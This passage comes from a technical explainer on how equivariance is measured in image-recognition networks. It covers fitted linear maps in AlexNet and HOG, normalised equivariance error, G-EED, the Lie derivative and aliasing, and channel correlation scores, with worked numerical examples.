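| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 1/3 | 2 | 1 | 2.33 |

All three sets of weights are perfect on the training images, but only the first is right about the new one. Choosing between them requires some preference beyond the training error, and Lenc and Vedaldi express it as a penalty in the quantity they minimise:

E(A_g, b_g) = λ R(A_g) + (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(f(gx_i), A_g f(x_i) + b_g).

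The first term is a regulariser R, weighted by λ. R is large for matrices the researcher considers implausible. The second term is the average distance ℓ between the actual and predicted responses over n training images.

The map can be fitted by least squares with no penalty, by ridge regression, or by forward selection. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. Forward selection picks the useful inputs one at a time and allows at most k non-zero coefficients in each row of the map's matrix.

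The table shows why ridge regression is a poor choice here. Of all the weights that fit both training images, those in the table's last row have the smallest sum of squares (0.67, against 1 for the true rule), so ridge regression with a weak penalty gives weights close to them. Penalizing squares favors several small weights over one large one, but a permutation matrix has one large weight in each row. With k = 1, only the true rule fits both images.

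### Results on HOG

On 1,000 test images, forward selection with k = 5, which leaves only 0.2% of the coefficients non-zero, gave the smallest error. Ridge regression came second, and least squares overfitted badly. The clearest comparison is the half turn, which rearranges the HOG entries exactly. Forward selection recovered this rearrangement and had no error, while least squares and ridge regression did not recover it, although both could have represented it. A large error can therefore come from the fitting method even when a perfect linear map exists.

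Forward selection over all inputs is slow, and most of the search is unnecessary. If a quarter turn moves the top left of the image to the top right, the new responses at the top right should depend on the old responses near the top left. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore trace each position back through the transformation and allow non-zero coefficients only for the m × m cells nearest the resulting point.

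For arrays of 9 × 9 cells, restricting the fit to neighbourhoods of 3 × 3 cut the fitting time from 281 seconds to 13. For 3 × 3 arrays the gain was negligible (from 1.67 seconds to 1.23), because the neighbourhood covers most of the array. The restriction also reduced overfitting. In a test with a 45-degree rotation, the three methods performed almost equally well for neighbourhoods of up to 3 × 3, so the restriction provided most of the benefit that had previously come from the sparsity penalty.

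An error in HOG units is hard to judge by itself. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore trained a classifier to tell cat faces from dog faces, rotated or rescaled the test images, and used the fitted map to undo the change in the responses. Accuracy stayed close to its original level at every angle and scale. Without the map, accuracy fell quickly, particularly under rotation.

### A transformation layer for convolutional networks

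The next tests used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Its third convolutional layer has 13 × 13 positions and 384 channels, or 64,896 units, so a full A_g would have about 4.2 billion coefficients.

Weight sharing makes most of the coefficients in an unrestricted linear map M_g unnecessary. A rotation, flip or rescaling acts the same way on every part of the image, and the layer applies the same filters everywhere, so the rule for mixing channels should also be the same at every position. Lenc and Vedaldi build M_g as an extra network layer, the transformation layer, which first moves the responses to their new positions, leaving each in its channel. It then mixes the channels by applying one bank of small linear filters at all positions. With 3 × 3 filters, the map for AlexNet's third layer has about 1.3 million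 coefficients.

An edge that leans right in an image leans left in its mirror image. The map must therefore move the response to the mirrored position and also transfer it from the channel for right-leaning edges to the channel for left-leaning ones. If the map only moved positions, the later layers would receive a mirrored outline in which every slanted edge leans the wrong way.

The new positions can fall between grid points, as most do after a 45-degree turn. The first version of the method rounds to the nearest point, and the 2018 journal version interpolates between the four nearest. Lenc and Vedaldi found intermediate rotations slightly harder to reproduce than quarter turns, and suspect that interpolation and the image edges cause the extra error.

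### Judging the map by what later layers do with it

The distance between predicted and actual responses treats every response as equally important, but the rest of the network may rely on some and ignore others. Lenc and Vedaldi avoid choosing a distance by testing whether the network can still do its job. Split the network into the layers up to the one under study, f, and the remaining layers, h. The task-oriented loss replaces the second term of the objective with

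(1/n) Σ_i ℓ(y_i, h(A_g f(g⁻¹x_i) + b_g)),

where y_i is the correct category of image i and ℓ is now the loss that originally trained the classifier. The image undergoes the inverse transformation g⁻¹, the map has to compensate for it, and the later layers classify the result. Only the map changes during fitting.

They compared the two losses on vertically flipped photographs. AlexNet's top-1 error, the share of images whose category it gets wrong on its first choice, was 43% on normal photographs and 75% on flipped ones. For the first two convolutional layers, forward selection on the responses matched the task-oriented loss in classification and needed fewer training images. It worked best with 25 non-zero coefficients per row, so even these layers needed denser maps than HOG did.

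From the third layer on, maps fitted to the task gave a much lower classification error, while maps fitted to the responses still reproduced the responses more accurately. In the journal version, Lenc and Vedaldi checked whether this was because they had fitted the responses before ReLU, where the maps might have been fitted partly to negative values that ReLU sets to zero. Measuring the distance after ReLU helped slightly, possibly because that version also used more training data, but the distance still predicted classification poorly.

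The disagreement also limits what the task-oriented loss can show. A map fitted this way is trained on the correct labels, and it can succeed without reproducing f(x), provided that h classifies its output correctly. In effect, it is an extra trained layer that adapts the network to flipped images. A low classification error therefore shows that one linear layer can make the information in the responses usable, which is a weaker claim than f(gx) = M_g f(x). Researchers who want to claim the equation also need to measure the reconstruction error.

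### Results for AlexNet, layer by layer

The table gives AlexNet's top-1 error when a map fitted with the task-oriented loss compensates for the transformation at one layer. The rescaling shrinks each side of the image by a factor of √2. The error on unmodified photographs is 43%.

| Layer with the map | Horizontal flip | Vertical flip | Rescaling | Quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 44% | 75% | 61% | 75% |
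| Convolutional layer 1 | 43% | 43% | 45% | 44% |
| Convolutional layer 2 | 45% | 46% | 48% | 46% |
| Convolutional layer 3 | 45% | 46% | 49% | 47% |
| Convolutional layer 4 | 44% | 48% | 49% | 49% |
| Convolutional layer 5 | 44% | 51% | 50% | 53% |

At the first layer, the map removes nearly all the damage from a vertical flip or quarter turn. This can be explained largely without training, because first-layer responses are close to the pixels, and these changes only rearrange pixels. At the fifth layer, the map recovers 22 of the 32 percentage points lost to a quarter turn. Lenc and Vedaldi suggest that deeper layers hold more specialised information, and that a map may not perfectly reproduce the effect of changes that were absent from training.

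Horizontal flips barely affect the network, so a map has almost nothing to correct. Mirrored scenes are common in photographs, and training often adds mirrored copies. Lenc and Vedaldi say the same of rescaling, writing that learning a map is no better than leaving the features unchanged. Their figures do not support this if "unchanged" means using no map, since a learned map lowers the error from 61% to between 45% and 50%. The statement makes more sense as a comparison with a map that moves positions but leaves the channels alone.

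The journal version repeated the tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two deeper classifiers. Maps were easy to fit for the early layers of all three networks, and harder to fit for fully connected layers than for convolutional ones. ResNet-50 remained more equivariant in its deeper layers than the other two. Lenc and Vedaldi attribute this to its higher spatial resolution at depth, since a coarse grid can't represent where things have moved.

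Lenc and Vedaldi also used the maps to estimate how far a cat's head is tilted. The direct method rotates the image through each candidate angle and recomputes the responses each time. The faster method computes the responses once and applies a fitted map for each angle. With responses from AlexNet's third convolutional layer, the average error was 13.3 degrees for the direct method and 11.6 for the maps, while always guessing the same angle gave 23.8. With the fifth layer, the maps did worse, at 13.4 degrees against 10.1. The maps were between 8 and 13 times faster on the network layers tested. They had been fitted on general photographs without cats, so the test is also evidence that they meet the requirement that one map should work for all inputs.

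### Reading invariance off the fitted map

If a channel is invariant, the best predictor of its response after the transformation is its own response before it, moved to the new positions. The channel's row in the fitted map then has a large weight on the channel itself (the diagonal entry) and small weights on the others. Lenc and Vedaldi score a channel's invariance by dividing the length of the whole row by its length without the diagonal entry.

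For example, take a layer with three channels and filters that cover a single position. If the first channel's row is (0.9, 0.1, 0.2), its length is √0.86 = 0.93. Without the first entry the length is √0.05 = 0.22, so the score is 4.1. If the row is instead (0.1, 0.9, 0.2), the score is 1.01, because the second channel supplies nearly all of the prediction.

They then replace the highest-scoring rows with rows that only copy and rescale the channel's own response, and check the classifier's performance. The number of invariant channels is the largest number of rows they can replace without performance falling by more than 5% relative to the fitted map. The shares of invariant channels in AlexNet were as follows:

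| Convolutional layer | Horizontal flip | Vertical flip | Rescaling | Quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 55% | 99% | 44% |
| 2 | 51% | 18% | 27% | 11% |
| 3 | 62% | 34% | 77% | 31% |
| 4 | 89% | 32% | 98% | 26% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 18% | 98% | 22% |

Most channels are invariant to horizontal flips and rescaling by the third or fourth layer. About half of the first layer's channels are invariant to vertical flips and quarter turns, but no later layer has more than about a third. The second layer has a smaller share of invariant channels than the first for every transformation. Lenc and Vedaldi explain that even if all channels of a layer are invariant, the spatial pooling that follows may not be.

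The fitted map first moves the responses to their new positions, so in this table a channel counts as invariant if its feature map turns or flips with the image and its values stay in the same channel. Quiroga and colleagues call this same-equivariance, and such a channel can still score as variant on their measure.

The shares also depend on the classifier, because replacing the row of a channel that later layers hardly use has little effect on classification, whether or not the channel is invariant. A tolerance of 1% or 10% instead of 5% would also give different counts.

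A second test in the journal version compares the full map with one that only moves positions, instead of scoring rows. If the two give the same classification error, mixing the channels adds nothing and the channels are already invariant. Invariance to horizontal flips grew steadily with depth. In the early layers, moving only the positions hurt classification considerably, as expected when the edge channels no longer match the edges.

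### Fitted maps in 2026

Krey, Neukirch and Strodthoff (2026), in *How Far Does a Shared Linear Map Go?*, applied the approach to three newer networks and a wider range of changes. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network. SwinV2 and DINOv3 are vision transformers, which split an image into patches, and the response for each patch can depend on the others. ConvNeXt and SwinV2 were trained on labelled images and DINOv3 on unlabelled ones. The changes included rotations, flips, colour shifts, coloured squares covering part of the image, and edits by an image generator, such as switching on a car's headlights.

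Krey and colleagues' simplest map moves the positions if the change requires it, then multiplies the response vector at every position by the same matrix. The transformation layer already had this sharing across positions, although they present it as a step beyond earlier work. Their map is essentially a transformation layer whose filters cover one position. Their work adds new kinds of change and a comparison with more flexible maps: a small non-linear network applied to each position separately, a convolutional network, and a transformer that takes all positions as input.

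For ConvNeXt and SwinV2, the single matrix often predicted the responses to new images almost as well as the flexible maps. It was less consistent for DINOv3, where it did much worse at the middle stage. The transformer map scored best overall, and its main advantage was on changes that add something at a particular place, such as a teddy bear or a coloured square.

The simple map fails on coloured squares because it applies the same matrix at every position. If two positions hold the same response vector, the matrix gives both the same output, so it can't add red to only one of them unless the responses also carry information about position. A map with separate weights for each position could easily add the square, so the poor fit in this case is due more to the chosen class of maps than to the network.

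Krey and colleagues judged success partly by turning the mapped responses back into images with a generative model and using another model to check whether the edit was visible. They acknowledge that it is unclear how much the map and the image generator each contribute to the result. A generator trained on realistic images may correct flaws in a mapped response.

Similarity between predicted and actual responses can also mislead, because a small edit leaves most of the response unchanged, so even the identity map scores well. A more informative test compares the predicted and actual changes from the original response. It uses the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. In ConvNeXt's last stage, the cosine averaged about 0.82 to 0.87 for global image changes such as rotation and conversion to greyscale, and was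 much lower for local edits.

For horizontal flips it was close to zero, even though the reconstructed images looked right. Krey and colleagues suggest that the main linear structure of the responses does not capture this change. A simpler explanation is possible if the measured change excludes the effect of moving the positions. Krey and colleagues also found that this move alone reproduced a horizontal flip without visible loss, so the remaining change would be small and may be mostly noise, which no map could predict. This would agree with the near-complete invariance to horizontal flips that Lenc and Vedaldi found in AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

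Both the linear and the transformer maps predicted changes that were too small, by roughly a quarter for large changes. Maps fitted to minimise average error tend to do this whenever they cannot fully predict the target, because predicting a small change adds less error than predicting a large change that turns out to be wrong.

In a further experiment based on the composition rule, Krey and colleagues fitted a linear map for a 10-degree shift in hue and applied it 36 times, which should lead back to the original colours. In every case the map broke down before the last step. They attribute this to gaps in the training colours and accumulated error. Small errors do grow quickly under repetition. If a map makes a response 3% too large at each step, the response will be almost three times its correct size after 36 steps. A map can therefore have a low error when applied once and still fail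 as a representation of the group.

Lyu, Liu and Yan (2026), in *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning*, make composition the main test. They require each transformation to correspond to an invertible matrix, and these matrices to obey the composition rule. They repeatedly applied fitted linear maps to the responses of vision transformers. The predictions stayed accurate for transformations that can be applied in any order, such as shifts, but became less accurate with longer sequences of three-dimensional rotations, where order matters.

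Lyu and colleagues argue that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do better, because working out the result of a long sequence of such rotations takes more successive steps than it can perform. This argument seems to overlook that the network receives only the final image, after the rotations have already been applied. For example, a group of rearrangements of a row of five pixels can be as complicated as the group in the proof, yet the raw pixel values satisfy the required equation exactly, with permutation matrices and without any layers.

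The measured deterioration could also arise because turning an object in depth reveals surfaces that the first image did not show. The response to that image may therefore lack the information that any map would need to predict the new response.

Other researchers build the map into training. *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (2026) trains a network for handwritten digits together with an operator that acts on its internal responses. The network's accuracy stayed nearly constant over degrees of transformation that were not in the training data, while the accuracy of the same network without the operator fell sharply. This shows that training can produce a representation with a simple M_g, whereas fitting a map afterwards tests whether ordinary training has done so.

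### What a good or bad fit shows

A small error on new images means that a map in the chosen class predicts the transformed responses for images like those in the test. Whether an error counts as small depends on how well trivial maps do. If the responses to all photographs are similar, a map that always returns the average response will have a modest error. If the transformation is slight, so will the identity map, which returns the original response unchanged. A fitted map provides evidence of equivariance beyond invariance only to the extent that its error is lower than both.

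A large error can have several causes. The layer may have lost information that the new response depends on, so no map M_g exists. An exact map may exist but lie outside the class chosen for fitting. Or the class may contain an exact map that the fitting method failed to find, as happened with ridge regression for the 180-degree rotation of HOG features.

A linear fit can almost entirely miss an exact relation between responses. For example, a unit might encode the orientation of a curve with responses of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. A quarter turn adds 0.25 to the response, except that 0.75 goes back to 0. The old response determines the new one exactly, but the best straight line through the four pairs leaves 96% of the variance of the new response unexplained. If two units instead encode the same orientations as (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the quarter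 turn becomes the linear map from (a, b) to (−b, a), and the error is zero. Both codes hold the same information, but only the second counts as equivariant under a linear test.

The same thing happens with squared responses, which occur in some real networks. In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) constructed an exactly equivariant representation that contains squares. Linear maps fitted to its responses had errors near 0.7, compared with about 1 for an affine map fitted to randomly paired responses.

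Narrower classes of maps can exclude linear relations as well. Suppose a transformation turns the responses (a, b) into (2b, a/2), which a linear map describes exactly. An orthogonal map cannot reproduce this change because it can only rotate and reflect the response vectors, and here their lengths change. This restriction matters in practice, since Krey and colleagues found that their fitted matrices stretched some directions much more than others.

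Researchers usually choose linear maps because a network's next layer also starts with weighted sums. *SEIS* adds that moving pixels on a grid is a linear operation and that convolutional networks process their responses mainly by linear steps, so the relation between responses should stay approximately linear despite the non-linear functions in between. This is reasonable for flips and quarter turns. The argument gives less support for using linear maps with changes such as switching on headlights, which are not linear even in the pixels.

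Fitting several classes of map to the same responses helps distinguish the possible causes of a large error. If a non-linear map that acts on each position separately predicts responses to new images clearly better than a linear one, the relation at that layer is at least partly non-linear. If maps predict well only when they use all positions, the prediction depends on context from elsewhere in the image. If even the most flexible map fails, the layer may have lost the information, although too little training data would give the same result. If only very flexible maps succeed, the result is little evidence of equivariance, since an unrestricted map exists for any invertible representation.

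## How is equivariance measured when the expected change is specified in advance?

Fitting a map requires many pairs of responses, and a poor fit may be due to the fitting method. Researchers avoid both problems when they can specify M_g before they measure. For a network's final output, the task usually determines M_g. If a network predicts the force on each atom of a molecule, rotating the molecule should rotate every force by the same angle. For a hidden layer, M_g is a hypothesis. Researchers might hypothesize, for example, that each channel's map rotates with the image while its values stay in the same channel.

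### Equivariance error and its normalisation

The equivariance error for an input x is the distance between the actual response to the transformed input and the response that M_g predicts:

error = ‖f(gx) − M_g f(x)‖.

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose four slightly irregular curve detectors output (1.0, 0.2, 0.0, 0.2) for a curve and (0.3, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1) for the same curve after a quarter turn. The cyclic shift predicts (0.2, 1.0, 0.2, 0.0) for the turned curve. The actual outputs differ from this prediction by 0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0.1, so the error is √0.03, or 0.17. If we instead test for invariance, M_g is the identity and the error is 1.01. A large error can therefore mean that the layer follows a rule other than the one specified.

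The error also grows with the size of the responses. Multiplying all of them by 10 raises it from 0.17 to 1.73, although the detectors follow the shift exactly as well as before. Dividing the error by the length of f(gx) corrects for this, but a constant background shared by the responses can then make the layer look more equivariant than it is. Adding 5 to every response leaves the original error at 0.17 but makes f(gx) 11 times as long, so the normalized error becomes 11 times smaller even though the detectors follow the shift no better.

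A better divisor is the shuffled-pair baseline, the error from comparing the prediction for one image with the output for the transformed version of another. Suppose a different curve gives (0.0, 0.2, 1.0, 0.2) after the quarter turn. Its distance from the prediction for the first curve is 1.17, so the normalised error is 0.17/1.17, or 0.15. In practice, one averages both distances over many images.

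| Change to the responses | Error | Divided by length of response | Divided by shuffled-pair baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Multiply all by 10 | 1.73 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Add 5 to all | 0.17 | 0.016 | 0.15 |

A ratio near 1 means that the prediction matches the right image no better than a wrong one. If a layer gives the same response to every image and M_g leaves that response unchanged, both distances are 0 and the ratio is undefined, so the layer cannot get a good score.

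*EquiVLA* (2026) reports an unnormalised error for a robot-control model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Rotating the scene should rotate the planned movement. Over 500 observations and eight rotations, the average error was 7.754 for the original model, 0.837 after the researchers made its final stage equivariant, and 0.284 after they also changed the image processing. The comparison is reasonable if the three models plan movements of similar size. But 0.284 is hard to interpret without knowing the size of a typical movement. A model that always output zeros would have an error of 0. The error also combines positions, orientations and gripper width in one distance, so it depends on the units of each.

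### Spread around the orbit average

Kvinge and colleagues generalise the equivariance error to a family of measures called G-empirical equivariance deviation, or G-EED, where G is a finite group of transformations:

E(f, G) = (1 / (|D| |G|)) Σ_x Σ_g m(f(gx), M_g f̂(x)).

Here D is the set of test inputs, |D| and |G| are the numbers of inputs and transformations, and m is a distance chosen by the researcher. The term f̂(x), which replaces f(x), is the average of f(gx) over all transformations g for which M_g is the identity. In an equivariant network, f(gx) equals f(x) for each of these transformations, so f̂(x) also equals f(x).

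In a test for invariance, M_g is the identity for every g, so f̂(x) is the average response over the orbit, and G-EED measures how far the responses spread around it. Suppose a unit responds to an image at four rotations with 4, 8, 8 and 8. The average is 7, the distances from it are 3, 1, 1 and 1, and their mean is 1.5. Measuring distances from the response to the unrotated image instead would give a mean of 3 if that response is 4, but 1 if it is 8. Using the orbit average removes this dependence on which version counts as the original.

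If only rotation by 0 degrees leaves the responses unchanged, f̂(x) is just f(x), and G-EED is the average of the plain error. In an intermediate case, one unit should detect horizontal stripes and another vertical ones. A quarter turn should swap their responses and a half turn should change nothing, so f̂(x) averages the responses at 0 and 180 degrees.

For a classifier's final output, Kvinge and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence as m. It compares two sets of probabilities and is 0 when they are equal. If a network gives a photograph probabilities of 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog, and gives its mirror image 0.5 for each, the average probabilities are 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. The divergences from this average are 0.12 and 0.09, so the image contributes their mean, about 0.10.

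For the vector that a network passes to its final classifying stage, Kvinge and colleagues use either Euclidean distance or negative cosine similarity, divided by the average distance or similarity between different images. This division can change which network appears more invariant. Suppose network A gives rotated versions of an image an average similarity of 0.90 to their orbit average, and different images a similarity of 0.30. Its score is −0.90/0.30 = −3.0. If network B's similarities are 0.98 and 0.70, its score is −1.4. Lower scores mean more invariance, so A appears more invariant, although B keeps the versions of each image closer together. Kvinge and colleagues suggest this as one reason why a rotation-equivariant network scored as less invariant than an ordinary one with cosine similarity but more invariant with Euclidean distance.

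The version for classifier outputs has no such divisor, and networks with random weights scored as more invariant than trained ones on it. With Euclidean distance and the divisor, the same random networks scored as much less invariant.

For hidden convolutional layers, the measure rotates each channel of f(x), computes its cosine similarity to the same channel of f(gx), and averages over channels. The result is again negated, so larger values mean less equivariance, although the paper treats higher scores as more equivariant when it discusses its channel results. This version assumes that values stay in their channels, so curve detectors that exchange responses when the input rotates would score badly. Kvinge and colleagues treat permutations of channels separately.

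Most of their tests used 50 images and eight rotations in steps of 45 degrees. They acknowledge that G-EED requires a known group and a known M_g, so it can't be used for changes of background, for example. Even in networks designed for these rotations, equivariance declined from block to block, and the researchers suspect that this is because interpolation errors accumulate.

### The Lie derivative

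Many transformations are continuous, so any finite set of angles or shifts used to test equivariance is somewhat arbitrary. In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) instead measure how fast the error starts to grow as the transformation increases from zero.

Let g_t be a transformation by an amount t, such as a rotation by t radians, and let M_t be the corresponding map on responses. Transform the input, compute the response, and undo the transformation on the response:

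F_t(x) = M_t⁻¹ f(g_t x).

If f is equivariant, F_t(x) equals f(x) for every t. The Lie derivative Lf(x) is the rate at which F_t(x) changes with t at t = 0. Averaging its squared length over inputs and dividing by the number of outputs d gives the local equivariance error:

LEE(f) = mean over x of ‖Lf(x)‖² / d.

For example, suppose a function f doubles the vertical coordinate of an arrow in the plane, turning (a, b) into (a, 2b). It leaves the arrow (1, 0) unchanged. Rotating this arrow by a very small angle t gives approximately (1, t). Applying f gives (1, 2t), and rotating back by t gives approximately (1, t). If f were equivariant, the result would be (1, 0), so it is off by (0, t). Dividing by t gives the Lie derivative, (0, 1), and this arrow contributes (0² + 1²)/2 = 0.5 to LEE. For a function that doubles both coordinates, the same steps give (2, 0), which is also its output for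 the original arrow, so its Lie derivative is zero.

A derivative describes only very small changes, but if it is zero at every input, the function is also equivariant to large ones. When t increases by s, the composition rule gives F_{t+s}(x) = M_t⁻¹ F_s(g_t x), so the rate of change of F at any t is M_t⁻¹ Lf(g_t x). If Lf is zero everywhere, F_t(x) therefore stays equal to f(x). For groups with several independent directions, such as horizontal and vertical shifts, the derivative has to be zero in each direction.

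In practice, researchers compute LEE on a sample of ordinary images, so a network could have a low error around upright photographs and still fail on photographs turned by 90 degrees. LEE can also mislead when outputs change in jumps. If a network returned only the name of the most likely category, its derivative would be zero almost everywhere, even if moderate rotations often changed the name. Gruver and colleagues instead use the category probabilities, which change smoothly. They also point out that equivariance to extreme changes, such as a shift by 75% of the image width, is not necessarily desirable.

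### Dividing the error among layers

The Lie derivative also shows how much each layer contributes to the error of the whole network. Take a network with an early part h and a later part f, and let N_t be the specified map on the responses between them. Because N_t followed by its inverse changes nothing, we can insert both:

M_t⁻¹ f(h(g_t x)) = M_t⁻¹ f(N_t N_t⁻¹ h(g_t x)).

The expression N_t⁻¹ h(g_t x) is the transform-and-undo procedure for h, and what surrounds it is the same procedure for f. The chain rule of calculus then gives

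L(f ∘ h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + J (Lh)(x),

where f ∘ h is the whole network and J is the matrix of sensitivities of f's outputs to its inputs. The first term is the later part's own error. The second is the early part's error after the later part has amplified or reduced it.

For example, suppose each part has a single response, the early part's derivative is 0.2 and the later part's is −0.3. If the later part multiplies small changes by 4, the early part contributes 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, and the total is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Applying the rule repeatedly gives one term for every layer. Gruver and colleagues compare the lengths of these terms, which can add up to more than the total error because terms can cancel. In the example, the lengths are 0.8 and 0.3, which add up to 1.1.

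All terms refer to the same final output, so there is no need to normalise for the size of each layer. With other measures, the choice of normalisation can determine the result. Suppose a layer with 10,000 responses has an unnormalised error of 100, and a layer with 100 responses has an error of 5. Dividing by the number of responses gives 0.01 and 0.05, so the smaller layer looks worse. Dividing by the square root of that number gives 1 and 0.5, so the larger layer looks worse. Gruver and colleagues found that the choice of normalisation greatly changed the apparent contributions of layers in a measure based on shifts by fractions of a pixel.

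The decomposition still requires a specified map at every stage. A different N_t would move error between the two parts without changing the total, because N_t cancels out of the left-hand side. In a steerable network, where a rotation also mixes channels, layers that are exactly equivariant would appear to have error if N_t only rotated each channel.

### Aliasing

Gruver and colleagues argue that most of the error comes from aliasing, which occurs when a grid is too coarse for the detail it has to represent. For example, if a row of an image has eight evenly spaced positions, a brightness wave with seven cycles across the row has the same values at those positions as a wave with one cycle, so the two waves are identical on the grid.

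Shifting the image then gives the wrong result. If the seven-cycle wave moves right by one hundredth of the image width, the one-cycle wave on the grid appears to move left by seven hundredths. An equivariant layer would have moved it right by one hundredth. Tests with whole-pixel shifts miss this aliasing. When the image moves right by one whole position, which is an eighth of the width, the apparent wave moves left by seven eighths. For a one-cycle wave, that is the same as moving right by one eighth.

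The Lie derivative can express the error exactly. In one dimension, if H_n is the strength of the wave with n cycles, a(n) is the number of cycles it appears to have on the grid, and v is the speed of the shift, the squared length of the Lie derivative is

(2π)² v² Σ_n H_n² (a(n) − n)².

With eight positions, waves of fewer than four cycles keep their frequency, so a(n) = n and they contribute nothing. For the seven-cycle wave, a(7) is −1, where the minus sign means the direction is reversed, so the factor (a(n) − n)² is (−1 − 7)² = 64.

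Two common operations in networks cause aliasing. Keeping only every second position halves the number of cycles that the grid can represent. Applying a nonlinear function creates finer waves from coarse ones. For example, squaring a three-cycle wave gives a constant plus a six-cycle wave, which is too fine for eight positions. ReLU adds fine waves because cutting off negative values creates sharp corners.

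Gruver and colleagues measured how much different parts of several trained classifiers contributed to the equivariance error, using 100 images according to their main text and 20 according to the appendix. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from downsampling and non-linear functions. In vision transformers, the largest contribution came from the first step, which turns image patches into vectors, and the rest was spread fairly evenly across the later non-linear layers. The same was true of Mixers, which combine information from different patches with fully connected layers.

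In ResNet-50, each layer's share of the error was almost the same for shifts, rotations and rescaling. The researchers take this as evidence that aliasing is the main cause. The inference isn't secure, because errors from all three transformations pass through the same later layers, which amplify some errors more than others, and that alone would make the shares similar. The formula and the large contributions from operations known to cause aliasing are stronger evidence.

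### Convolutional networks and vision transformers in 2022

In the same study, Gruver and colleagues measured the Lie derivative of 410 image classifiers for shifts, rotations and shearing. More accurate models tended to have lower equivariance error. Among models of similar accuracy, they found no significant difference in this error between convolutional networks and other architectures, although convolution is meant to provide equivariance to shifts. Two measures based on shifts of several pixels showed similar trends.

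Confidence may explain part of the relation between LEE and accuracy, because LEE uses category probabilities. With two categories, the same small change in a network's internal score changes a probability of 0.5 about 25 times as much as a probability of 0.99. An accurate model that is also more confident will therefore have a lower LEE, even if its internal scores are no more stable.

Equivariance error depended on training and scale as well as architecture. Blur-Pool, which blurs channel maps before downsampling, reduced the error of ResNet-50, but larger models and larger training sets often reduced error more. For ResNeXt-50, which has nearly the same design, an improved training procedure had an effect comparable to Blur-Pool's. That procedure included Mixup and CutMix, which blend or splice training images and have no obvious connection with equivariance.

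All types of model had larger errors on test images than on training images, and the largest on medical images unlike those in training. The increase was similar for convolutional networks and transformers. Gruver and colleagues also took a vision transformer pre-trained on photographs and trained it to classify randomly rotated handwritten digits. It misclassified 1.14% of the test digits, compared with 0.68% for the best of the specially designed networks they list and 2.28% for Cohen and Welling's. This suggests that training can replace much of the built-in symmetry on this task, though pre-training gave the transformer an advantage unrelated to rotation.

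### Correlating channels

LEE describes a network's output, and its layer terms measure effects on that output. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert, 2023) instead compares hidden channels directly, using Pearson correlation, which subtracts each map's average before comparing the patterns. Cosine similarity doesn't subtract the average, so adding the same constant to two different maps can make them appear similar. For example, the maps (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) peak at different positions and have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding 5 to every value raises their cosine similarity to 0.99 but leaves their correlation at −0.33.

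The choice of similarity measure matters when comparing layers, because average activity varies with depth. In a ResNet-44 trained on small colour photographs, invariance scores based on cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.63 with the layers' average activity, compared with 0.11 for scores based on Pearson correlation.

Bruintjes and colleagues compute two scores for each channel c and average each over the layer:

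Invariance score = the correlation between channel c of f(gx) and the transformed map of channel c of f(x).

Equivariance score = the highest correlation between channel c of f(gx) and the transformed map of any channel of f(x).

The paper's printed formula for the invariance score omits the transformation of the map. This step must be intended, because the paper states that the equivariance score is never lower than the invariance score, which would be false without it. A channel that detects round spots scores high on both, since its map turns with the image. A channel that detects curves at 90 degrees has a low invariance score under a quarter turn, but a high equivariance score if another channel detects the same curves at 0 degrees.

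The researchers checked the scores on two small networks with hand-made filters. One had round filters, and the other had filters that were rotated copies of one another. The first network scored as perfectly invariant and the second as perfectly equivariant.

Taking the highest correlation inflates the equivariance score because some channels will correlate by chance. In a layer with 512 channels of 7 × 7 positions, the best match among maps of independent random numbers would have a correlation of about 0.4. A shuffled-pair baseline would show how much of a score is due to chance. The formula also selects the best match for a single input, whereas equivariance requires the same match to hold for all images. Finally, the score does not check that the matches form a consistent family, since several channels may match the same one.

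### Accuracy, augmentation and width

Bruintjes and colleagues compared the scores of six ImageNet classifiers with their accuracy, using 2,000 images. The classifiers were four convolutional networks, a vision transformer and a Mixer. In early and middle layers, models with higher scores for shifts tended to be more accurate, and in the final output, ranking the models by this score gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Scores for rotation had little relation to accuracy before the final stages. With only six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so the result for hidden layers is weak evidence.

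To test data augmentation, they trained ResNet-44 three times with each of several methods and measured the effect of diagonal shifts of 1 to 16 pixels. Random cropping, which shifts the training images, and RandAugment, which applies a random mixture of changes, both raised the scores in the middle, late and final parts of the network. Mirroring and CutMix made no clear improvement, and CutMix lowered the score in the middle part. CutMix alone is therefore unlikely to explain the benefit of the training procedure that Gruver and colleagues tested, although they measured the output of a different network.

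Bruintjes and colleagues trained a 40-layer network at one, two, four and eight times its basic width, and the hidden layers' equivariance scores for shifts fell as width increased. Invariance at the output stayed about the same. They suggest that a small network has to represent images more efficiently and so learns more equivariant features. Chance matches cannot explain the result, since wider layers offer more possible matches and should score higher.

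In the early and middle layers of the six ImageNet classifiers, convolutional networks had higher scores than the transformer and the Mixer for both shifts and quarter turns. This is compatible with Gruver and colleagues' finding that architecture made little difference, because the two studies used different methods. Bruintjes and colleagues compared hidden layers and used whole-pixel shifts. Gruver and colleagues compared the outputs of models with similar accuracy and used infinitesimal changes, which reveal aliasing that whole-pixel shifts do not.

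For shifts, the invariance and equivariance scores were the same, so channels did not exchange responses. For quarter turns, the equivariance score was clearly higher in early layers. Families of rotated detectors would produce this difference, but choosing the best match also raises the equivariance score.

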